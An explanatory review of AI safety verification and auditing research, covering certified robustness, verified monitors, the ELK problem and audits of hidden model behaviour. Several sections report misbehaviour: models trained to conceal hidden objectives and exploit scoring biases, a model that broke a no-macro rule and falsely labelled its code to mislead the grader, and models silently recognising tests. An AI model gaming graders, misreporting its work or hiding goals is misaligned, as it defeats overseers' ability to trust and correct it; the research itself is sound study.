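The proof considers the most fragile classifier that would still give the common answer on 99 per cent of noisy copies. If an attacker shifts the image by a distance *d*, that classifier gives the same answer on a share of the copies equal to

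$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right).$$

For a shift of 1.0 the share is still 63 per cent, so the answer stays the same. At 1.16 the share falls to 50 per cent, and beyond that the answer could change. Cohen and colleagues also proved that these probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, so a stronger guarantee requires knowing more about the network.

In practice nobody can calculate the probabilities exactly, so the method estimates them by sampling, which limits the radius it can certify. If all of 100 noisy copies give the same answer, a researcher can be 99.9 per cent confident only that *p*<sub>A</sub> is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75. With 1,000 unanimous copies, the lower bound rises to 0.993 and the radius to 1.23. Sampling also means that each certificate has a small chance of being wrong and that each new image needs its own set of samples.

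The method also reduces ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories of photograph, Cohen and colleagues' best classifier for a radius of 0.5 classified 67 per cent of images correctly, and 49 per cent both correctly and with a certificate. For a radius of 3.0 they needed four times as much noise, and the figures fell to 44 and 12 per cent.

Other certificates avoid sampling by limiting how much the network's output can change. If an output score *f*(*x*) can change by at most *K* for each unit of change in the input, its sign cannot change within a distance |*f*(*x*)|/*K* of *x*. Multiplying the layers' individual limits gives a value for *K*, but the product grows quickly. Fifty layers that each stretch distances by at most 10 per cent give a *K* of about 117, so the certified distance is only about |*f*(*x*)|/117.

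Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) kept *K* at 1 in *LipNeXt* by building the network from operations that never stretch distances. They scaled it to between one and two billion weights, whereas most earlier networks of this sort had at most 32 million. They had to leave out attention, an operation central to modern language models, because there is no straightforward limit on how much it can stretch distances.

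These certificates may also cover only one type of input. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies smoothing to models that accept both pictures and text, but certifies only the picture. Text is harder to certify because adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of an instruction. Even for pictures, the certificate shows only that the answer stays the same, not that it is right. If a classifier has learned to label a weapon as harmless, smoothing can certify that wrong label.

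### An unverified controller with a verified monitor and backup

Engineers can also leave the neural network unverified and prove properties of the simpler parts around it. In this design, the network is the main controller, and a monitor hands control to a backup when the system is in danger of leaving the safe region. Engineers have to show that the monitor acts early enough, that the backup can recover from any state in which it might take over, and that the network cannot bypass either of them. They don't need to prove anything else about the network.

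Suppose a drone must stay inside a boundary. Its top speed is 20 metres per second, the backup controller can slow it by 4 metres per second every second, and the monitor checks its position every half second. The drone can travel 10 metres between checks and needs another 50 metres to stop, so the monitor should hand over to the backup whenever the boundary is within 60 metres. The drone will then stay inside however badly the main controller behaves. But if a tailwind halves the braking, stopping takes 100 metres, and the drone could overshoot the boundary by 50 metres. The guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about wind, which the monitor could also be designed to check.

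Dalrymple and colleagues recommend watching for signs that the world model is wrong and disabling the AI if they appear, but note that switching a system off isn't always safe, for example when it is driving a car. Their proposed self-driving car meets a full specification in the situations its designers modelled. In other situations, a backup maintains a smaller set of core safety rules and relies on weaker assumptions about the surroundings. The car is therefore designed to degrade gracefully, losing performance before safety. Developers can also approve an AI for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or stop, so each proof covers a shorter time.

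Safeguarded AI, a British research programme, has changed its original plan but still includes this design. Its May 2026 programme thesis (Ammann, *Safeguarded AI*) describes systems in which a single certificate for safety, robustness and performance covers the main controller, monitor and backup together.

### What happened when attackers tested a partly verified system

The US military research agency DARPA tested partial verification against skilled attackers in a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes its work on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots.

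DARPA first gave professional security testers six weeks with the original vehicles and their documentation and source code. The testers found serious weaknesses in all of the vehicles. They could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the quadcopter themselves.

Over the next 16 months, researchers replaced much of the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that this code was free of the memory errors attackers commonly exploit and would discard any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials. They also proved that any valid message reaching the quadcopter would eventually affect the motors. The testers had another six weeks with full documentation, and this time they failed to break in.

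The next phase tested what happens when only part of the software is verified. Both vehicles now had a computer running seL4, a small operating-system core with a proof that its code meets its specification. seL4 isolated the verified, security-critical code from an area that ran ordinary Linux with unverified camera software. DARPA gave the attackers full control of the Linux area from the start, but after six weeks they had neither escaped from it nor disrupted the flight of either vehicle. In one test they attacked from inside the quadcopter while it was flying and destroyed its camera software, but it kept flying normally.

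In the final phase, the researchers added a verified monitor that kept the helicopter inside a set area. It did so even against malicious software that a disloyal maintenance worker had loaded or that was already on a camera when it arrived.

These results support the claim that a verified component can contain an unverified one. The attacks also tested whether the proofs' assumptions matched the real machines, which no proof could have established. But the attackers were human, had six weeks, and were not allowed physical access or attacks on the hardware. Jamming could still have stopped messages from reaching the quadcopter. Ammann warns that AI systems are getting better at attacking software, so today's attackers may be considerably stronger.

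seL4 also shows how a finished part can have standalone safety value. Its team had completed the proof before HACMS began, and Fisher and colleagues say that its existence was crucial to DARPA's decision to fund the programme. HACMS could then use seL4 to protect vehicles whose other software remained unverified.

seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code and 480,000 lines of proof. The team spent two person-years designing and building it, eleven proving it correct, and another nine improving the proof tools. Ammann expects AI to reduce the work such proofs require, and Safeguarded AI is now building tools for that purpose.

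### Proofs about small transformers

The HACMS researchers proved properties of code that people had written. Proving properties of an algorithm that a network has learned in training is much harder. Jason Gross and colleagues attempted this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to pick the largest number from a short list, then proved lower limits on how often the networks were right.

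The simplest way to prove something about a network is to run it on every possible input. For lists of four numbers with 64 possible values each, this takes about 17 million runs, and for a language model it would be impossible. A shorter proof has to use some understanding of how the network works, so that one argument can cover many inputs. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds on performance.

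The main obstacle was noise in the weights. Each explanation left small errors unexplained, and the bound had to hold even if they all added up in the worst possible way. Later in 2024, Chun Hei Yip and colleagues extended the approach to networks that do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces), and explained a type of layer that had been a major obstacle to short proofs. Both projects studied networks far smaller and simpler than a general-purpose model. For now, their results are useful mainly as a demanding test of mechanistic explanations, because a vague explanation cannot produce a good bound.

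### Do proofs about a model of the world apply to the world?

A common objection is that proofs apply to a mathematical description, which may be wrong. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that verification cannot produce strong guarantees about the physical world, and that most AI threats people want to rule out are too complex to model adequately.

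Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, set out the missing step precisely. Suppose researchers prove a property *Ĝ* of a model, and want the corresponding property *G* to hold for the real system. They need a set of assumptions *A* that connects the two:

$$\hat{G} \wedge A \Rightarrow G.$$

If a proof's assumptions fail, the proof remains valid but no longer supports any conclusion about the real system. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on systems that combine software with physical machinery, such as robots. The papers often left assumptions about sensing and perception vague, and rarely stated those about neural networks explicitly.

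Fisher and colleagues describe a case in which such assumptions failed. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and it has a proof of correctness that covers part of it. In 2011 researchers reported 325 bugs in various compilers, including some in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in an unverified section and in the compiler's description of the hardware. In the verified middle section, the researchers found none of the errors they had found in every other compiler, even after about six years of processor time.

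Dalrymple and colleagues offer several replies to the objection. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens where knowledge is poor. This works for uncertainty the modellers know about, but not for effects none of them has thought of. They also argue that an AI able to reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans would need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. That may be true, but a model inside an AI is not much use to a verifier unless people can extract and audit it.

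Their most persuasive reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Others can then challenge the assumptions, and a monitor can check for signs that they have failed. This is a good reason to prefer a proof to an equally broad argument with hidden assumptions, but it does not show that the assumptions are true.

Narrow component guarantees avoid much of the objection, though they also cover less. A proof about seL4 requires a description of a programming language and a processor, which engineers can write down and test, while a proof that an AI will never harm anyone requires a description of almost everything the AI could affect. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is poisonous, since that also depends on facts about human cells.

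### Guarantees about intentions and guarantees about surroundings

The guarantees with the best practical evidence come from mechanisms that restrict what a general-purpose model can reach or do, such as secure partitions, geofences and backup controllers. These work equally well whether the model is helpful, faulty or hostile, which makes them attractive when nobody can verify its aims. But they don't control what passes through permitted channels, so a language model that cannot escape from its computer can still give harmful advice or write code with a hidden flaw.

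For some outputs, a verifier can check those channels too. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI that translates a program from one language into another and supplies a proof that the two versions do the same thing. A few hundred lines of human-written code can be enough to check such a proof, so users do not have to trust the AI or understand its reasoning. A malicious translator could still exploit anything the specification omits. Most advice has no comparable specification of a correct answer.

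Smoothing makes a model harder to manipulate with altered pictures, but it does not guarantee anything about the model's aims. Assume-guarantee reasoning could include a guarantee about those aims only if someone had already established it by other means. Proofs about a network's learned algorithm come closest to providing one because they concern its internal computation, but so far they have established only that networks are accurate on simple tasks, not that they lack harmful goals.

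Dalrymple and colleagues consider addressing intentions more directly, with a specification that an AI must never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. This would avoid the need to model every consequence of the advice, but verifying it would require a reliable way to find out what the AI believes.

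## Are methods for reading out a model's knowledge useful if they work only in restricted settings?

Methods that read out a model's knowledge only in restricted settings are already useful for finding faults that people can then confirm by other means. They are much less useful for showing that a model hides nothing, because nobody knows how often they miss secrets that researchers did not plant. ARC hoped to remove that doubt by solving eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) completely, and explained why success in an easy setting may not carry over to a hard one.

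### Two reporters that fit the same data

In the diamond example, Christiano and colleagues imagine a *predictor*, a network that takes the camera's current view and a plan of action and predicts what the camera will show next. Developers attach a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train the reporter on the easy cases, where people can follow what happens.

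This training could produce two different kinds of reporter. A *direct translator* puts the predictor's understanding of the situation into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in the building, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from what they would see. If a thief steals the diamond and fakes the camera image well enough, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator answers that it is safe.

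Both reporters give the same answers in the easy cases, so the training data can't distinguish them. If people sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better because it copies those mistakes.

### One counterexample is enough

ARC judges a proposed solution through a game in which a "builder" suggests a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation where that method would produce a dishonest reporter. The breaker only has to show that the situation is plausible, not that it is likely. But the failure must be clear-cut, meaning that the model understands the question, gives an obviously wrong answer, and knows that it is wrong.

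In one round, the builder suggests having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the true answers. Suppose there are 100 software flaws in the camera that a person might think of, and the operator exploits one that the onlookers overlook. A reporter that copies the onlookers then answers wrongly and is penalised. The breaker replies with a reporter that checks for all 100 flaws. It passes every test a human operator could set, but misses an attack based on physics that no human knows. The builder might then use AI assistants to teach people more physics. The breaker then supposes that training a predictor uncovers new facts more efficiently than the assistants can explain them.

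ARC uses this strict standard because a method that works on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. The standard also lets researchers reject ideas on paper, without waiting for experiments.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new proposals for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) from a model. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. A proposal could win if none of the counterexamples ARC had already published defeated it. No proposal was a full solution, and ARC described new counterexamples to the main groups of winners.

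One winning idea was to penalise a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the world changes only slightly. For example, a thief might hide the theft behind a screen showing a picture of the diamond, and raise the screen faster on each attempt. Once the screen goes up between two camera frames, no frame shows it moving, so the human simulator's answer flips from "stolen" to "safe", while the direct translator's answer stays "stolen". ARC objected that a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" would then be a tiny change inside the predictor but a large change in meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would also change abruptly.

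The most common winning idea was to reward a reporter whose answers help a second AI, usually by letting that AI reconstruct the predictor's internal state. ARC objected that the reporter could secretly pass information to the second AI through its choice of words, or through made-up answers to questions nobody can check.

The worst-case standard doesn't distinguish partial success from complete failure, because a method that would work on 99 out of 100 plausible networks fails it, just like a method that would work on none. But applying the standard produces a list of specific ways to fail, which experimenters can look for. The Alignment Research Center's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* addresses the task of telling a safe diamond from tampered cameras, as part of the center's move towards mechanistic explanations.

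### Models that give wrong answers on cue

Other researchers have tested methods in settings where they know the truth. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made 96 models by training each of eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. Each resulting model answered correctly when the name Alice appeared in the question and followed a false rule when the name was Bob. In addition problems, for example, a sum counted as correct under Bob's rule only if its first digit was one too high.

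The researchers then trained *probes*, which are simple formulas that turn a network's internal activity into a score. They trained them on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The best method reached 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe that had learned Bob's answers and 0.87 for one that had learned Alice's. It therefore recovered about three-quarters of the gap:

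$$\frac{0.79-0.53}{0.87-0.53} \approx 0.76.$$

When a model gave Bob's false answer, its internal activity usually still contained the true one. Activity in the later layers sometimes followed the false answer instead, so the result depended on which layers the researchers examined. In one model, varying the phrasing of the questions also cut the average recovery across methods from 63 to 41 per cent.

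The experiment did not distinguish between ARC's two reporters. People know the answers to these questions, so a probe that tracked what a well-informed person believes would have scored as well as one that tracked the truth. There was also no reason to expect the models to hide the truth from a probe.

Mallen and colleagues also built an anomaly detector, which learned what activity looks like on Alice's easy questions and flagged anything unusual. It separated Bob's questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95, but this doesn't measure how well it separated wrong answers from right ones. It scored well above chance even on three sets of questions where the models had barely learned to treat Bob differently, so it may partly have been reacting to the name.

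Even a genuine AUROC of 0.95 would make a rather noisy lie detector. If the scores for honest and dishonest answers follow normal curves of equal width, a developer could catch half of the dishonest answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the honest ones. If one answer in 1,000 is dishonest, 100,000 answers would produce 50 correct alerts and 999 false ones. A developer could use these alerts to choose which answers a person should investigate, but could not rely on the detector to decide which answers to believe. Mallen and colleagues point out that such a detector could still be a useful extra layer if its mistakes differ from those of existing checks.

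### Sensors that fail in known ways

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) uses a setting closer to the diamond problem, made up of generated short computer programs in which a "protector" and a "robber" alter the contents of a vault. Three measurements check for the diamond: the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In some programs the diamond goes missing but all three measurements are still positive, for instance because the robber leaves behind an equally hard rock and other code fakes the shine and the description.

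The training data had 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements were always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10 per cent had a missing diamond and three false positives. The detection methods could use the measurements but not the truth. In this setting, as in ARC's example, a reporter that repeats what the sensors suggest gives different answers from one that reports what happened.

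One of the better methods relied on clumsy tampering. When only some of the measurements have been tampered with, they contradict each other, which shows that something is wrong. The method trained a probe to recognise the model's internal activity during such contradictions, then applied it to cases where all the measurements agreed. More skilful tampering would produce fewer contradictions to train the probe on.

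On the diamond programs, four methods beat the simple baselines, though none matched a probe trained on the truth. The gains were smaller on stories about AIs faking their profits and on an artificial text-editing task. On the fourth task, spotting faulty code that passes its tests, the simple baselines did better than the new methods. Roger and colleagues considered this the most realistic of the four tasks and the diamond programs the least. The code task was also very hard for the models they used, so stronger models might do better.

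Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest because their probes are limited to one fixed question, while newer tools describe a network's activity in words. *Split Personality Training* (2026) mentions two of these tools, LatentQA and activation oracles, which train a language model to interpret another model's activity. Its own method trains a second personality inside the model to report what the model knows.

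### Secrets that researchers planted

Planting a secret in a model gives an auditor something definite to find. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. The first gave hints about a secret word, the second answered as if it knew the user's gender, and the third obeyed instructions written in a simple code. A smaller AI then acted as the auditor and tried to guess the secret.

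The best method was *prefilling*, which means writing the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and letting the model continue. Prefilling, or a variant in which the model writes the user's side of the conversation, exposed the user's gender and the coded instructions more than 90 per cent of the time. When the model was questioned directly, almost no method exposed the secret word, although asking for it in another language helped.

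Tools that read the model's internal activity also helped, but less. A model can refuse to answer a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may not show up in its activity. This could affect real audits too, because an auditor has to read the model's activity while it is using the knowledge.

The researchers told the auditor what kind of secret to look for, which a real auditor might not know. In the gender test, the auditor had only two possible answers to choose from. Planting a secret can also make it artificially easy to read. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the word and gender models without unrelated conversations, and the tools for reading internal activity worked unrealistically well on the word model. They corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated material.

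Finding a hidden objective is harder than guessing a word, because the auditor has to connect many odd behaviours to one cause. Marks and colleagues set this task for human teams in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), using a model trained to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. Three of the four teams found the objective. The same people can't repeat such an exercise, so researchers have since used AI agents instead.

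In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end of each attempt. The table shows how often one of the ten was right.

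| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many samples of the model continuing raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many samples of the model writing the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many prefilled answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus conversations collected by an automated auditor called Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

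The agent did worse with two of the tools than with chat alone. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. The three successful tools all used a second AI to write a wide range of prompts. The same techniques gave no improvement when the agent had to write its own prompts, partly because it often didn't use them. A method that can reveal a secret may therefore still be of little use to the auditor.

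Reading internal activity did help in some cases. On one of a set of models biased against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone. It found the bias in 8 attempts using a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's activity into features that people can label, and in 14 using an activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 attempts with prefilled answers and 15 with raw text, neither of which requires access to the model's internals.

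### Models that resist questioning

AuditBench also measured what happens when models are better at concealing planted behaviours. The researchers planted each behaviour by training some models on documents describing it and others on conversations demonstrating it. They then trained the models not to confess, some by giving them discreet answers to copy and others by also penalising confessions.

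The agent's success rate was highest on models that had learned from documents and copied discreet answers, averaging 51.3 per cent across all tools. It averaged 22.2 per cent on models that had learned from conversations and received penalties for confessing. On these harder models, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat, and 9 of the 12 lowered it.

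This difference determines how much a developer can learn from an audit that finds nothing. Suppose the developer initially sees a 10 per cent chance that the model has a hidden behaviour, and the audit has a chance *s* of finding one and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the remaining chance is

$$\frac{0.1(1-s)}{0.1(1-s)+0.9}.$$

The best tool succeeded 86.6 per cent of the time on the easiest models, which would lower the chance from 10 per cent to 1.5 per cent. With a success rate of 22.2 per cent, the chance would fall only to 8 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which of their models future systems will resemble, so a developer can't tell which of these figures applies.

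A positive finding is much easier to use than a negative one because people can check it. If the agent suspects that a model favours Russia, they can test this by asking the model more policy questions. Even an audit that succeeds 22 per cent of the time may therefore be worth repeating, provided somebody checks the agent's guesses.

The models had learned to conceal their behaviour in conversation, but not from tools that read their internal activity. A model might learn to conceal its behaviour from such a tool if developers used the tool's outputs to train it.

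### Putting internal activity into words

*Natural language autoencoders*, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, remove one of the restrictions on earlier methods, because nobody needs to know the right answers to train them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) starts with two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives a snapshot of the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, and describes it in words. The second copy tries to recreate the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction.

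If *h* is the original list of numbers, *ĥ* the reconstruction and *h̄* the average over many snapshots, the researchers measure success by

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\bar{h}\rVert^2}.$$

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. The trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This method closely resembles the most common winning idea from the ELK prize, in which a reporter is rewarded for helping another AI reconstruct the predictor's internal state. ARC rejected that idea because the reporter could hide a code in its wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so they relied mostly on the ordinary meaning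 of the words. The researchers still expect that enough further training would produce a code. ARC's counterexample may therefore be correct in the worst case without having ruined the method so far.

More immediately, the descriptions often contain false details. For a text on Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. General themes are more reliable than specifics, and a statement is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring words. People can check statements about the text by reading it, but they have no such check for statements about the model's reasoning.

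The researchers also tried the method on a version of Marks and colleagues' hidden-objective model. This model had learned about 52 biases in the systems that score AI answers from a fictional Oxford study, and further training had taught it to exploit 47 of them and conceal that it was doing so. In one case it put chocolate in recipes because it believed the scoring system favoured chocolate. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an AI auditor that could not search the training data identified the underlying motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with the new method, compared with less than 3 per cent with other tools.

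In earlier versions of this game, success depended on access to the training data. A real developer might not know which data to search, so finding the motive without that data is an advance. But the auditor still failed at least 85 per cent of the time, and the result depended on reading the right layer. Descriptions of a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the motive connecting them.

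### Secrets that nobody planted

The best evidence that these methods carry over to real models comes from faults that developers didn't introduce on purpose. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one conversation that mentioned vodka, the descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they found such examples when they looked.

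This case is the most convincing because the researchers could confirm the explanation independently. It is also a practical use of the method, since developers can repair faulty data once they know about it. But the model was not hiding anything, and anyone could see that it was answering in the wrong language.

A case from Claude Mythos Preview is closer to deliberate concealment. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros (stored sequences of commands), but it used one and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its program. The descriptions of its internal activity referred to misleading the grader, although the model wrote nothing about this. Anyone reading the program could confirm that the model broke the rule and that the label was false, but it is harder to establish whether the descriptions captured the reason.

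Anthropic has also used the method to find signs that models recognise tests without saying so. These signs appeared in 26 per cent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test, and in 16 per cent of runs of a test for destructive behaviour while coding, but in less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations with users.

Nobody can check directly whether a model believes it is in a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the method's estimates moved as they should. Rewriting test questions to look more realistic tended to lower the estimates. Strengthening or weakening internal activity associated with tests raised or lowered them as expected. These results suggest that the method detects something real, but they don't show how much it misses. In a test where the model could resort to blackmail, the descriptions revealed suspicion less often than the model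 openly expressed it, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 short pieces of each long response.

Anthropic has used the method in its pre-release audits of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Each snapshot takes hundreds of words to describe, so running the method on everything a model does would take too much compute. For now, it is better suited to investigating particular incidents than to continuous monitoring.

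### Do restricted settings remove the hard part?

One could object that these experiments leave out what makes ELK difficult, because researchers can only grade a method when they know the truth, and ELK is about cases where nobody knows it. A method could pass every such experiment by reporting what a well-informed person would believe, then fail when a model understood something that people did not.

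Planted secrets may also be easier to find than natural ones. Cywiński and colleagues' models learned their secrets in a single short round of training, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that such training alters only a small, readable part of a network. A goal that developed gradually over months of training might be spread much more widely through the network.

Researchers can partly address this problem by withholding from the method truths that they know themselves. Mallen and colleagues trained their probes only on easy questions, and Roger and colleagues withheld the true state of the vault, so both could measure how well a method worked beyond the cases it had learned from. Neither study tested methods on knowledge that no human has, but a method that fails these easier tests is unlikely to work on such knowledge.

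The objection also matters less for some uses than for others. Someone investigating an incident needs a good lead, and can reject a false one after checking the training data or running another experiment. Someone who wants to rely on a model's report about a plan that nobody understands can't check it in these ways, so the difference between ARC's two reporters matters as much for them as it did in 2021.

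Developers would learn more from restricted experiments if researchers loosened the restrictions one at a time and recorded how quickly each method got worse, as AuditBench did for concealment. Researchers could do the same for human error. For example, they could train a reporter on answers from people who are sometimes fooled by a model's plans, then have experts who know what really happened grade it. Unlike a direct translator, a human simulator would repeat the mistakes in its training data.

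## What has ARC's search for mechanistic explanations produced short of its goal?

ARC's search for mechanistic explanations has produced better ways to estimate the average behaviour of random networks, and near-complete explanations of a few tiny trained ones. None of this would yet make a deployed model safer. The search began as a way round the problem of the two reporters. ARC wants to explain how a network produces its behaviour and use the explanation to predict what the network will do, instead of training a model to answer questions honestly.

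### Explaining a network during training

ARC calls these *heuristic explanations*, after the informal arguments mathematicians use to judge whether a statement is likely to be true before they can prove it. For example, a rough calculation that treats prime numbers as if they occurred at random predicts infinitely many pairs that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Such arguments can be wrong, because they treat events as independent unless a connection between them is known. ARC's "no-coincidence principle" is the conjecture that whenever a heuristic prediction fails badly, there is a reason for the failure that somebody could add to the argument.

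People would not be able to read a heuristic explanation of a large network. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC expects that the explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. A separate program, called an estimator, would use the explanation to calculate how the network behaves.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to build the explanation while the network trains, recording each piece of structure as it appears in the weights. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View* justifies this by noting that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a finished network could be that obscure, studying its weights would be hopeless, but somebody who had watched the training might still understand it. ARC hopes that finding the explanation will take about as much computation as training,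 which would roughly double the computation needed to produce a model.

The first use for an explanation is estimating how often rare events happen. Suppose a developer has a "catastrophe detector", perhaps a team of AIs, that labels each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. One process searches for the kinds of input most likely to cause a catastrophe, while another trains the model to make catastrophes less likely on those inputs. Both require an estimate of how often catastrophes happen, and if they are very rare, running the model and counting them would take far too long.

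ARC illustrates how an explanation could help. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once, each condition holds one time in a million, and the three are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is then

$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

A developer would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see a single case, but could look for the conditions separately with about a million runs for each, or three million in total. Each condition would then turn up only about once, so the estimate would be crude. With 100 million runs per condition, each would turn up about 100 times, and the estimate would typically be within 17 per cent of the truth.

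The saving requires the three conditions to be independent. If they always occurred together, the chance of a catastrophe would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A model that caused a catastrophe deliberately would probably meet all three conditions together, so the explanation has to rule out such a connection between them.

The second use is *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which means flagging an output that looks normal but arises for an unusual reason. In the diamond example, a detector would flag a faked camera picture because such pictures are usually caused by a real diamond in the vault. This would address ELK directly, although the detector could also flag outputs with unusual but harmless causes. ARC says that nobody has managed to turn the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, and that it is now "mostly on the back burner".

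### The matching sampling principle

Since 2025 ARC has judged its methods against random sampling, the ordinary way to estimate a network's average output. Random sampling means running the network on random inputs and averaging the outputs. The expected squared error of this estimate is the variance of the output divided by the number of runs.

The *matching sampling principle* is ARC's conjecture that, for every type of network, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling in about the same computing time, if it has a suitable explanation no longer than roughly the size of the network. Let *M* be the network, θ its weights, π the explanation and *G* the estimator. Each input has two parts, a context *c* and a remainder *x*. The condition on the error is

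$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\left(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right)^2\right] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\left[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right].$$

The left side is the estimator's squared error, averaged over contexts, and the right side is the error of sampling. Without the contexts, the explanation could just be the correct average written as a number. An explanation that has to work for a randomly chosen context must describe something about how the network operates.

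ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic estimator never assumes that unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour. Suppose a simple heuristic argument predicts that a network's average output is 0, but the output is 1 on all of the first 100 inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would correct its prediction for those 100 inputs and keep predicting 0 for the rest until the explanation gave a reason to change. This would be a strange way to treat an ordinary network, but it makes sense if the network might behave differently whenever it recognises a test.

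The principle requires a method only to match sampling, because some computations are effectively random and no explanation can predict them without checking. ARC expects, but has not shown, that a method that always matches sampling would do much better on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit. The principle gives ARC a measurable target, but it does not reduce risk until there is an estimator for the kind of network people use.

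### Rare outputs in small transformers

ARC tested rare-event estimation on language models before it adopted the principle. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used transformers with one, two and four layers. They fed each model random text of a given type, such as Spanish words or fragments of computer code, and estimated how often it would choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word). They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each type to find the true rates, and picked tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The estimation methods could use only the equivalent of 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

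Two of the methods used *importance sampling*, which searches for inputs that make the rare token more likely and then corrects for having favoured them. If an input is 1,000 times more common in the search than in the original text, each success on it counts as only 1/1,000 of one.

The method closest to ARC's ideas records the model's internal activity just before the output and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent and pairs every first part with every second part, so 65,536 records give about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the token, so the method doesn't need to find an input that produces it.

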